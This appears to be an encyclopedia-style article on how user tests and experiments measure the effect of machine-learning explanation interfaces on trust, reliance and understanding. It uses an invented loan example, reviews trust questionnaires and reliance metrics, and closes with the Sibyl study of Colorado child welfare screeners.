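# User testing of machine-learning explanations and their effect on trust

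## Explanation interfaces and what it means to trust a model

An explanation interface is the part of a system's screen that shows why a machine-learning model gave a certain output, for example with a chart of the factors that counted or a sentence in plain English. The model learns from past examples how to turn a set of facts, say about a loan applicant, into a prediction. It is often so complicated that even its developers cannot tell by inspecting it why it made a particular prediction. The people who build these interfaces usually hope that users will understand the model better and trust it more. In user testing, designers or researchers check whether this happens by watching people use the interface and asking them about it.

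### The expectation that explanations build trust

Programs gave reasons for their conclusions long before machine learning became common. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, such as the medical program Mycin, used hand-written rules, and their designers wanted them to state their goals and strategies, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019). Models that learn from data usually contain no such rules. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme on explainable AI (XAI). It covered the psychology of explanation and the design of explanation interfaces, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field. Lenders had a separate reason to want explanations, because two US laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require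 them to give applicants their reasons for refusing a loan.

Much of this work promised that explanations would increase trust. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, presented IBM's open-source explanation toolkit and called insight into a system's decisions a key component in fostering trust and confidence. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a research seminar, recall that the original vision in 2016 was for users without AI knowledge to reach "appropriate trust". Later work often dropped the word "appropriate", and the evidence that explanations increase trust is mixed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies for *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, and about half of the studies that measured trust found that explanations raised it. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue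 in *Trust and Reliance in XAI* that one possible cause of the disagreement is that researchers have used the word "trust" for different things.

### One refusal in five formats

In an invented example, Ines asks a bank for a £12,000 loan. She earns £28,000 a year, owes £9,000 on other loans, missed two repayments in the past twelve months and has held her job for six years. The bank's model turns these facts into a risk score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends only if the score is below 0.5, the same threshold as in the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025). Ines scores 0.62, so the bank refuses. Five interfaces might explain the refusal as follows.

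| Format | What Ines might read |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Average applicant: 0.40. Missed repayments +0.14; existing debt +0.11; income +0.04; years in job −0.07. Your score: 0.62. |
| Rule | Applicants with two or more missed repayments in the past year and debts above 30% of income score above 0.5. |
| Similar past case | An earlier customer earned £27,500, owed £9,400 and had missed two repayments. She borrowed £11,500 and stopped repaying within a year. |
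| Counterfactual | If you had owed £3,000 instead of £9,000, your score would have been 0.48 and we would have lent you the money. |
| Plain-language text | We refused your application mainly because you missed two repayments last year and already owe a lot for your income. Your steady job helped, but not enough. |

A feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the two most common methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases similar to the one being explained. SHAP estimates how much each input adds when it is combined with different sets of the other inputs. Adding Ines's SHAP scores to the average applicant's 0.40 gives Ines's prediction of 0.62 (0.40 + 0.14 + 0.11 + 0.04 − 0.07). The numbers are exact,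 but a reader may still not know how to interpret them. In the study *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), one participant accepted that an applicant's debts were relevant but could not see why they should count for minus seven.

A rule covers a whole region of applicants. The software tool *ReasonX* (2026) produces such rules and can also return a contrastive rule marking the nearest region where the decision would be different. A similar past case comes from the model's training data, but participants in the study by Binns and colleagues objected that one person's bad outcome does not mean the next person will have one too.

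The counterfactual explanation goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which defines it as a statement of this form: the model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on; if those variables had had the values *v*₁′, *v*₂′ and so on, with everything else constant, it would have returned *p*′. Ideally the change is as small as possible. The statement describes only how the output depends on the inputs, so the bank can give it without revealing how the model works. A decision usually has more than one counterfactual. Ines might have scored 0.47 without the missed repayments, but she cannot undo them, whereas she can pay off debt. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change. People may also disagree about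 which facts those are. For *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), an experiment with refused home loans, 20 researchers first judged which features an applicant could act on.

Two other explanation formats are used with image models and language models. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model's prediction, such as the edge of a skin lesion. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer.

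### Scope and faithfulness

Researchers call the explanations in the table local because each explains a single decision. A global explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model, for instance with a chart of how the risk score rises with each missed repayment across all applicants, or with a small decision tree that imitates the model. Arya and colleagues use a lending case to show who needs which kind. A loan officer checking a recommendation may want to see similar applicants, while a refused applicant wants to know what to change. A bank executive wants assurance that the model's recommendations are reasonable in general, which calls for a global explanation. The +0.14 on Ines's screen would be a poor guide for the executive, because the same two missed repayments may count for much less when the applicant has no debts.

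An explanation can also misrepresent the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that other researchers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction, and plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose that the bank's model had relied on Ines's postcode, and that a second program, trained on letters by past loan officers, wrote the plain-language text. The letter about missed repayments would be just as convincing, but false. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where the reason carries legal weight, as when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

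An explanation has to be checked against the model itself. Readers cannot judge its accuracy by studying it more closely, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Stumpf and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to change whatever the explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes. If the bank sets Ines's missed repayments to zero and her score stays at 0.62, the letter gave the wrong reason.

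An explanation that helps people make better decisions is not necessarily faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose interface highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to accept predictions with highlighted words and reject those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misinformed them about the model's reasoning. Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach because any explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg want tests that measure how faithful an explanation is in a given use.

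The gap matters most where the explanation is fluent text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' self-explanations favour plausibility, partly because of how developers train the models. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects studies in which reasoning traces left out factors that had affected the answer, and warns that rational-looking text can raise trust without justifying it.

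### Trust, reliance and understanding

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and much of this research still uses that definition. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they have to ask about it. People's answers to a trust question or questionnaire are their stated trust. Reliance is behaviour, namely how far people follow the model's advice in their decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides failures of reliance into over-reliance, which is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice.

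Tested understanding is how accurately people answer questions about the model's behaviour or predict its output. It can differ from self-rated understanding, which is how well they say they understand the model. Calibrated trust is high where the model performs well and low where it performs badly.

Ines has no say in whether the bank uses the model, so the people to study are the loan officers, who see its recommendation before they decide. An officer can show any one of the four outcomes without the other three. One officer rates her trust in the model at six out of seven because head office chose it, but still decides every file on her own judgement. She can't say which facts change the score, and her trust is just as high for the kinds of applicant the model gets wrong. A colleague rates his trust in a good model at two out of seven, but follows it all day because overriding it means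 writing a report and he has forty files on his desk. A former analyst on the same floor can predict the score of nearly any new applicant. He distrusts the model despite its excellent record because he thinks it weighs missed repayments crudely, and he overrules it. In another branch, where the model does badly, an officer has watched loans it approved default and rightly trusts it very little. She ignores its advice and has no idea how it works.

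The officers are invented, but research on automation gives reasons to expect people like them. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, because workload, self-confidence and the effort of using a system also play a part. Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. They also compare two studies of explanations. Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, defined trust as the share of cases in which people went along with the model, and found that highlighted text and examples raised it. Cheng and colleagues explained a university admissions algorithm, measured trust with a questionnaire, and found that comprehension improved but trust did not change. These results do not contradict each other, because the first study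 measured reliance and the second measured stated trust.

Whether more trust is good depends on the model. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use both cases to argue that trust should match what the automation can do.

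*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) adds the condition that trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, the paper proposes measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring again. If the officers' trust does not fall, it came from something else, perhaps a polished screen. On this view, explanations should raise trust in a model that deserves it and raise distrust in one that does not. An explanation that makes an officer more suspicious by revealing the role of Ines's postcode has therefore succeeded.

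General suspicion does not cure over-reliance, however. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. An officer who follows every recommendation also gets 80 right. A warier officer who follows a random half and does the opposite in the rest gets only 50 right, 40 by following and 10 by overriding. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) draws the same general conclusion, that people should withhold reliance if, and only if, relying would be wrong. To do that, an officer has to tell good advice from bad, which is unusually hard to learn in lending. Officers can see which approved loans went bad, but as Stumpf and colleagues point out, nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

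### Usability tests and controlled experiments

People test explanation interfaces for two different purposes. In a usability test, a few intended users try the interface so that its designers can find and fix faults. Mutlu, in *Usability Testing*, a set of university course slides, says designers do this "formative" testing repeatedly, with small numbers of users, while the design is still changing. On the bank's screen, an officer might read "+0.14" as a 14% chance of default, or take the plus sign for good news. One such misreading can be reason enough to relabel the chart and test again to see whether the new label works.

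A controlled experiment estimates how much difference the explanation makes. Researchers randomly assign people to different versions of the interface, usually including one without an explanation, and compare the groups. Any claim about trust needs the version without an explanation, because if nine out of twelve officers say they trust a model when its score comes with a feature attribution, they might have said the same about the score alone. The consultancy Userfocus argues that the long-running dispute over how many participants a usability test needs involves a category error, because one side is talking about finding problems and the other about measuring how well the design works.

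Binns and colleagues used both approaches in turn to study how fair people find automated decisions about loans and insurance. The team first tried out wordings informally and noticed that people generally paid little attention to the explanations, so it moved the explanations into dialog boxes. Then 19 people thought aloud in a laboratory while working through 15 cases each. Some complained that the precise figures looked arbitrary, and others that a statistic about women's bank accounts gave an applicant nothing to act on. The team then randomly assigned 325 people online to five groups of 65 to test whether the style of explanation changed their ratings. Four groups saw different styles of explanation and one saw none.

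## How studies measure trust, reliance and understanding

*To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. Other researchers measure reliance, by recording how often people go along with the model, but call it "observed trust". Rong and colleagues also use this label.

### Trust questionnaires

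The quickest way to measure trust is to have people rate a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation". In nine of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, the researchers wrote their own trust questions, and five of the nine used only one statement. But a loan officer who answers "five out of seven" might mean that she thinks the model is accurate, that she believes the bank chose it in good faith, or that she would feel safe following it. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide to evaluation methods, describes a two-question scale that at least separates trust from intended reliance by asking people whether they trust the machine's outputs and whether they would follow its advice.

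Longer questionnaires cover more aspects of trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measured trust as the average rating of four statements, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". The most popular questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, before most current uses of machine learning. People rate its 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven of the statements express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system".

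Scharowski and colleagues report an estimate that more than half of the publications that use an existing trust questionnaire change its wording. The change may be as small as replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", but people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, and few researchers check whether the changed questionnaire still works.

Hoffman and colleagues built a newer scale for explainable AI by selecting and adapting statements from older ones. *Measures for explainable AI* lists its eight statements, each answered from 1 to 5. They include "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" and "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Some of the others, such as those about how quickly the tool works and about liking to use it for decisions, have little to do with trust as Lee and See define it. Answering the statements about correctness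 is close to estimating the tool's accuracy, and people in research on medical predictions hardly separated accuracy from trust.

The Situational Trust Scale measures trust in a particular situation, with eight statements for AI systems in general and six in a version for automated driving. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead offers a questionnaire about explainability, with groups of statements on transparency, usability and simulatability, which is how well people feel they could predict what the system will do. Scores on it correlated with trust and performance. The researchers identified these three groups only after collecting the data, so the structure needs to be confirmed with new participants.

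### What checks of the trust scales found

Researchers usually report a questionnaire's internal consistency, which is how far people's answers to its statements rise and fall together. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale with *k* statements,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the single statements / variance of the total score).

For example, if the answers to two statements each have a variance of 1 and each person gives the same answer to both, the total has a variance of 4 and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2/4) = 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total has a variance of 2 and alpha is 0. Omega is a similar coefficient that allows some statements to reflect the common attitude more strongly than others. Researchers often treat values above 0.8 as good. A high value shows that the statements measure something in common, but not that they measure trust, since four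 paraphrases of "I like this system" would also produce a high value.

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest check of Jian's scale for AI, with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The system worked well in one video and failed badly in the other. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The scale clearly distinguished the good systems from the bad ones. Average trust was 4.53 out of 7 for the good chatbot and 1.78 for the bad one, and 4.13 and 1.86 for the cars. Internal consistency was high, with an alpha of 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements (omega 0.95 and 0.89).

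Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, so many researchers reverse the five distrust answers and average all 12 into a single score. Scharowski and colleagues tested this with factor analysis, a method that checks whether one underlying attitude can account for the pattern of answers, and found that it couldn't. The RMSEA, a common index of misfit, was 0.157, but it should be below 0.06. With trust and distrust as separate attitudes, it fell to 0.103, which is still too high. In another analysis of the same data, even after the researchers dropped two of the statements, the model with two attitudes fitted well for only one of the four videos.

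Separate scores for trust and distrust would be useful if the two are really distinct. Someone may trust a chatbot to write poems and distrust its scientific references, and an average of the two would look like indifference. A good explanation of a bad model should increase distrust, but only about 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure it. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to negatively worded statements, which could also explain their result.

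Hoffman's scale did better in the same experiment. A single attitude explained the answers reasonably well for all four videos, and the scores correlated at 0.93 with the trust half of Jian's scale. But Hoffman's scale has only one negative statement, so it cannot measure distrust separately. The experiment also gives little evidence of how well either scale detects small differences, because the videos contrasted a working system with an absurdly bad one, whereas a study of explanations usually compares two screens for the same model.

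Smaller studies tend to get less consistent answers. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German trust-in-automation scale and reported an alpha (internal consistency) of 0.729 for trust and 0.684 for distrust. The two scores correlated at −0.6, so people with higher trust scores usually had lower distrust scores, but with many exceptions.

### Satisfaction and usability

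Many studies measure satisfaction with the explanation rather than trust in the model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Its Explanation Satisfaction Scale includes statements such as "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail" and "This explanation of how the [tool] works is useful to my goals". People can agree with all these statements and still be mistaken about how the model works.

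The evidence for the scale was thin when it appeared. At a meeting of DARPA-funded researchers, 35 people judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. They report an alpha of 0.86, apparently calculated from these judgements and not from users' ratings of an explanation. Then eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones scored much higher (*d* = 1.5), but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p < .08). The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse and contained mistakes and irrelevant details.

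Later studies have used different versions of the satisfaction scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used eight statements, the last of which is about being able to judge when to trust the model. *Measures for explainable AI* lists only seven, omitting that one, and *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) also used seven. Total scores are therefore not always comparable across studies. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites two reviews that criticise how heavily the field depends on satisfaction ratings. One adds that laypeople's satisfaction may be a poor guide to an explanation's quality, because they know less than experts about the subject and the system.

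Usability tests often use John Brooke's System Usability Scale, which is older than explainable AI and applies to almost any product. Participants rate ten statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The odd-numbered statements are positive ("I thought the system was easy to use") and the even-numbered ones are negative ("I found the system unnecessarily complex"). Researchers subtract 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtract each even-numbered answer from 5, add up the ten results and multiply by 2.5. This gives a score from 0 to 100, which is not a percentage. A participant who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gets 3 points for each statement, so the score is 30 × 2.5 = 75.

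None of the ten statements in the System Usability Scale is about whether the system's output is correct. The closest is "I felt very confident using the system", but a user can agree with that because the buttons are where she expects them. A system with a clear interface can therefore score 90 out of 100 even if its model is bad.

### Reliance

Questionnaire scores predict behaviour only loosely. Sun found that people's scores on a scale of trust and intended reliance correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendations, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in that tendency.

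The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the model's. This rate alone does not show whether users followed correct or incorrect advice. Suppose two loan officers, user A and user B, each decide 20 applications with advice from a model that is right in 14 cases. Every decision is either to lend or to refuse, so a user who rejects wrong advice decides correctly.

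| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Agreement with the model | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Correct decisions | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. User A meets this definition. User B accepted 71% of the right advice and 67% of the wrong advice, so B could hardly tell right advice from wrong. B would have made two more correct decisions by accepting all the advice.

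Even the full table does not show how much the advice affected decisions, because User A may be an expert who never looked at the advice. Many experiments therefore have people decide once on their own, then show them the advice and let them revise. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that researchers need the first judgement to compare the person's decisions after advice with those of the AI alone, the person alone and the best possible combination of the two.

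Suppose B's first decisions were correct in eight of the 14 cases where the model was right, and in three of the six where it was wrong. B then disagreed with the model in nine cases and switched to its answer in three of them. The model was right in two of those three cases and wrong in the other. The usual measures then have the following values.

| Measure | Formula | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final decisions that match the model / all decisions | 14/20 = 70% |
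| Switch rate | switches to the model's answer / initial disagreements | 3/9 = 33% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | correct final decisions after initial disagreement / initial disagreements | 4/9 = 44% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice / cases where the user began wrong and the advice was right | 2/6 = 33% |
| Relative self-reliance | correct first decisions kept / cases where the user began right and the advice was wrong | 2/3 = 67% |

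In 11 of the 14 cases where B agreed with the model, B already held that opinion before receiving its advice. Agreement from the start is not a clear sign of reliance, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person and the model initially disagreed.

The last two rates in the table come from Schemmer and colleagues, who tested them with 200 people. They judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake, and the researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighted words from a LIME explanation. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = .05). Relative self-reliance hardly changed (71.9% and 69.5%), and neither did stated trust (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a study that used only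 a trust questionnaire would have found no effect.

When people give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

If an officer puts an applicant's risk at 40%, sees the model's estimate of 62% and settles on 51%, the weight of advice is (51 − 40)/(62 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. (Raees and Papangelis invert this fraction in their review of reliance measures.) The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Like the switch rate, the weight does not show whether the officer was right to change her mind.

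A combined score for appropriate reliance, which counts both following right advice and overriding wrong advice, can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If most of the advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the study found no evidence that explanations helped them distinguish right advice from wrong.

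Separate rates have drawbacks too. They rest on few cases, so if B had kept one more correct first decision, relative self-reliance would have risen from 67% to 100%. Asking for a decision before showing the advice also changes the task. At the bank, officers see the model's recommendation first, and having to commit to an answer may make people think harder than they would at work. Researchers also don't agree on terms. If over-reliance means the share of wrong advice that a person accepts, B's rate is 4/6, or 67%. Raees and Papangelis instead divide the number of correct first decisions abandoned because of the advice by the number of initial disagreements, which gives 1/9, or 11%. Research on language models has added the term "false trust" for a similar rate.

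### Tests of understanding

The easiest way to measure understanding is again to ask people, and studies have done this with statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". But people tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated systems, as *Measures for explainable AI* points out, and they often notice the gaps only when they have to explain the system themselves. Rong and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding often don't match their test results.

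Their review describes six kinds of test, which might look like this for the bank's loan model.

| Test | Question for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Predict the output | Will the model recommend a loan for this applicant? |
| Compare cases | Which of these three applicants will get the highest risk score? |
| Reach another outcome | Change this applicant's details so that the model recommends a loan. |
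| Name the inputs | Which of these facts does the model use? |
| Judge one change | Does a longer time in the same job raise or lower the score? |
| Predict failures | Is the model wrong about this applicant? |

Predicting the output is the most direct test, but it is only reasonable for models simple enough for a person to follow. Nobody can work through thousands of inputs in their head, so a low score may reflect the model's size rather than the quality of the explanation. A high score can also mislead, because when the model is usually right, an experienced officer who knows nothing about it can predict many of its recommendations by deciding the cases herself. The test should therefore include cases where the model does something an expert would not. *Measures for explainable AI* recommends a clear rationale for the choice of cases, and suggests that people also rate their confidence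 and explain each prediction.

Direct questions about the inputs avoid some of these problems. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, participants first predicted an AI's decisions and then rated how relevant each feature, such as a parchment's colour or word count, was to those decisions. Someone might predict well from a general impression of earlier cases without being able to name the feature that mattered.

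Open methods show more of what people believe. Participants can think aloud, draw a diagram of the system or explain it in their own words, and researchers can count how many statements from an expert's explanation appear in the responses, though the analysis takes a long time. *Measures for explainable AI* advises using more than one method because results from different tests do not always match. In one study it cites, people who drew better diagrams were not better at predicting. In another, people controlled a simulated factory process well despite having a limited and partly wrong idea of how it worked.

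### How often studies use each measure

Of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues reviewed, 31 measured trust, 22 asked participants to rate their own understanding, and 25 tested participants' understanding. Nine used both measures of understanding. Only three of the papers that measured trust also tested understanding, so most of the trust studies cannot show whether people who trusted a model more also understood it better.

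Raees and Papangelis counted the reliance measures used in 22 studies of appropriate reliance. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Ten measured relative AI reliance, nine measured relative self-reliance, eight used the agreement rate, eight used the switch rate and one used the weight of advice. In 20 studies, participants made at least one decision before seeing the advice. These figures overstate how carefully the field measures reliance, because the review excluded studies that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy.

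People can trust a model without trusting its explanations. An officer may rely on the bank's score because of its record and still think that the reasons on the screen are nonsense. Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues (2020), in *Should We Trust (X)AI?*, examined 21 comparative studies from 2015 to 2019. Fifteen measured how trustworthy people found the model. Of the 17 that included explanations, only three measured how trustworthy people found the explanation. *Measures for explainable AI* presents Hoffman's trust scale as a measure of trust in machine-generated explanations, but all of the scale's eight statements are about the tool.

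## Thirteen child welfare screeners test the Sibyl interface

Sibyl is an interface that explains machine-learning predictions to social workers who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe designing it with a county child welfare department in Colorado and testing it with 13 of the department's screeners. The study is an early one, as most earlier tools for explaining predictions were meant for data scientists or for technical fields such as medicine. The Colorado screeners, by contrast, had no training in machine learning and settled most cases by discussion.

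### The risk score and the people who use it

Child protection agencies in the United States received 4.3 million reports in 2018. They investigated 56% of them and found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of those investigations. Missed abuse can end in a child's death, and a needless investigation can harm a family for years.

In the Colorado county, a supervisor orders an immediate investigation if a child seems to be in urgent danger. A team of screeners discusses most of the other reports the next day. The team either "screens in" a case, which starts an investigation, or "screens out" the case, which puts it on record and may lead to an offer of services for the family. The county was introducing a model that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years and converts this estimate into a score from 1 to 20, where 20 is the highest risk. The model is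 a fairly simple regression, but it has 461 inputs, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and past court cases.

In December 2019 the researchers spent two days watching the teams work without the score. The teams spent five to ten minutes on each case, much of it listing "risk factors", such as a very young child, and weighing them against "protective factors", such as a trusted adult in the child's life.

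The researchers then watched by video as three teams, 19 screeners in all, each decided seven to nine real past cases with the model's score shown. In interviews afterwards, all three teams expressed reservations about the model. They tended to disregard the score when it contradicted their own view, and had no clear way of resolving the disagreement. One team said it did not understand the score well enough to use it accurately, and worried that colleagues might look only at the number and stop thinking critically. But the score sometimes made screeners reconsider, and one team went back to a family's history to find out why the score was so high.

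The screeners said they wanted to know why the model gave a particular score and how much each factor counted. They were also interested in what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The model cannot show this, because a factor that often accompanies removals in past records does not necessarily cause them.

### Five designs, one of them rejected

The researchers drew up five interfaces and showed them to the screeners before building the version for the user tests.

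| Interface | What it shows | Screeners' reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | How far each factor raised or lowered this child's score | The most interesting; they normally list risk and protective factors side by side |
| Sandbox | The new score if the user changes up to four factors, or if any one yes-or-no factor were reversed | Users might take it for advice or for real causes; better for reviewing decisions later |
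| Similar Cases | Timelines of past cases with similar factors | Could bias decisions |
| Global Factor Importance | How much each factor matters to the model overall | Easy to grasp, but too much to read during a decision; useful for training |
| Factor Distributions | The factors of past children with a given score, and how many of them the authorities removed | Too much to read during a decision; useful for training and for finding gaps in services |

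Case-Specific Details is a feature attribution based on SHAP. Each factor has a bar, which is red and points right if the factor raised the score, or blue and points left if it lowered the score. For a baby with two earlier reports, the child's age might have a long red bar, and the number of reports might have a blue bar because two is fewer than average among the children in the data.

The researchers had expected the Similar Cases view to build trust by letting screeners see how earlier cases turned out. But the screeners explained that their profession discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to past ones, since this can lead to bias or self-fulfilling prophecies. If a team investigates a family because the authorities removed a child from a similar one, the investigation makes another removal more likely. Volunteers from outside the profession might well have liked the view. County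 officials thought it could still help them review unusual scores afterwards, but the researchers left it out of the formal test.

### The two rounds of testing

Twelve data scientists and social scientists tried Sibyl first, so that the researchers could fix obvious problems before taking up the screeners' time. Thirteen screeners then tested it, two of them on a video call while sharing their screens. Both groups watched a short instruction video and then worked through seven cases. The case descriptions were real reports with changed names. The factor values came from artificial records that a program generated to resemble the real ones, because the county's data are confidential.

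For each case, participants read the report and the risk score, looked at whichever Sibyl views they wanted and decided whether to screen the case in. They then rated, on five-point scales, how confident they were in the decision, how much the score had affected it and how much they trusted the prediction. They also wrote what had made them trust the model more or less, and ticked the views that had helped. With seven cases per participant, the non-experts completed 75 of 84 possible case analyses and the screeners 73 of 91.

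The screeners called Case-Specific Details helpful in 91.8% of their analyses, and the non-experts in 90.7%. Both groups named Factor Distributions (20.5% and 8.0%) and the Sandbox (16.4% and 22.6%) far less often. Nobody in either group listed Global Factor Importance as helpful. The MIT news article *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* (Zewe, 2021) reported the first figure as "more than 90 percent of the screeners", but it is a share of case analyses, and one person could contribute up to seven.

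The test's design may explain some of this gap. Case-Specific Details opened first, and screeners short of time may not have looked at the other views. Global Factor Importance is the same for every child, so a screener who had learned from it at the start would have had little reason to tick it after the fifth case. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the general views might be more useful before screening begins. The result is good evidence that screeners want case-specific factors while they are deciding, but weaker evidence that the other views are useless.

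The groups also differed in how much they said they used the model. Non-experts reported using it "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for screeners. One non-expert, who could not make sense of a report, wrote that he or she would "completely defer to the model here". Another used the score to justify screening out a case without going through all the factors. People may have misjudged how much they relied on the model. Even so, the difference is large enough to justify caution about testing a professional tool on volunteers, who may rely on the model simply because they know nothing else about the case.

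### Reasons for trusting the score

The screeners wrote 56 answers to the question about what had changed their trust. Zytek and colleagues sorted them by the trust rating for the same case, counting "a moderate amount" or more as trust. They set aside three answers that did not fit the rating. In the other 53, the screeners gave the following reasons.

| Reasons for trust | Answers | Reasons for distrust | Answers |
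|---|---|---|---|
| The score agreed with the screener's own view | 10 | The score disagreed with the screener's own view | 3 |
| The list of risk and protective factors in general | 8 | The model ignored a key fact | 3 |
| Particular factors on the list | 8 | Some factors had the wrong weight | 2 |
| More information or understanding | 6 | The information was confusing | 2 |
| The number of factors on the list | 5 | The screener wanted more information | 2 |
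| The explanation agreed with the screener's own view | 3 | | |
| The Sandbox | 1 | | |

The most common reason for trusting a score was that it matched the screener's own view. This is a poor basis for calibrated trust, because a screener who wrongly thinks a child is safe will find a low score convincing. A score can improve a decision mainly when it differs from what the team already thinks, but teams had tended to disregard such scores in the earlier session.

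Twenty-one of the 41 positive answers mentioned something on the Case-Specific Details page. Zytek and colleagues count these as reasons for trusting the model, but some read more like comments on the family. For example, "the lack of protective factors" is a reason to worry about a child, and it would be a reason to trust the model only if the score was also high.

The simulated data may have caused some of the distrust. One screener complained that the report didn't match the information in the tool. The report was real but the factor values were simulated, so the mismatch could easily have come from the test materials rather than from Sibyl.

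### Faults found and fixed

Specific complaints about the screen helped the designers most. Sibyl originally listed all of the model's inputs, more than 400, although many had little or no effect on the score. One participant wanted to see only the "material risk and protective factors". The revised version shows the ten inputs that contributed most to the score and has a button for the rest.

A subtler fault came from how the developers had prepared the data. The model had one input for the child's age in years and several yes-or-no inputs for age groups, such as "child is less than 1 year old". The interface could show a long bar for an age group and almost none for age itself, which looked like a contradiction. In the Sandbox, a user could also change a child's age without changing the age group. The researchers merged such inputs into a single factor and added up their contributions.

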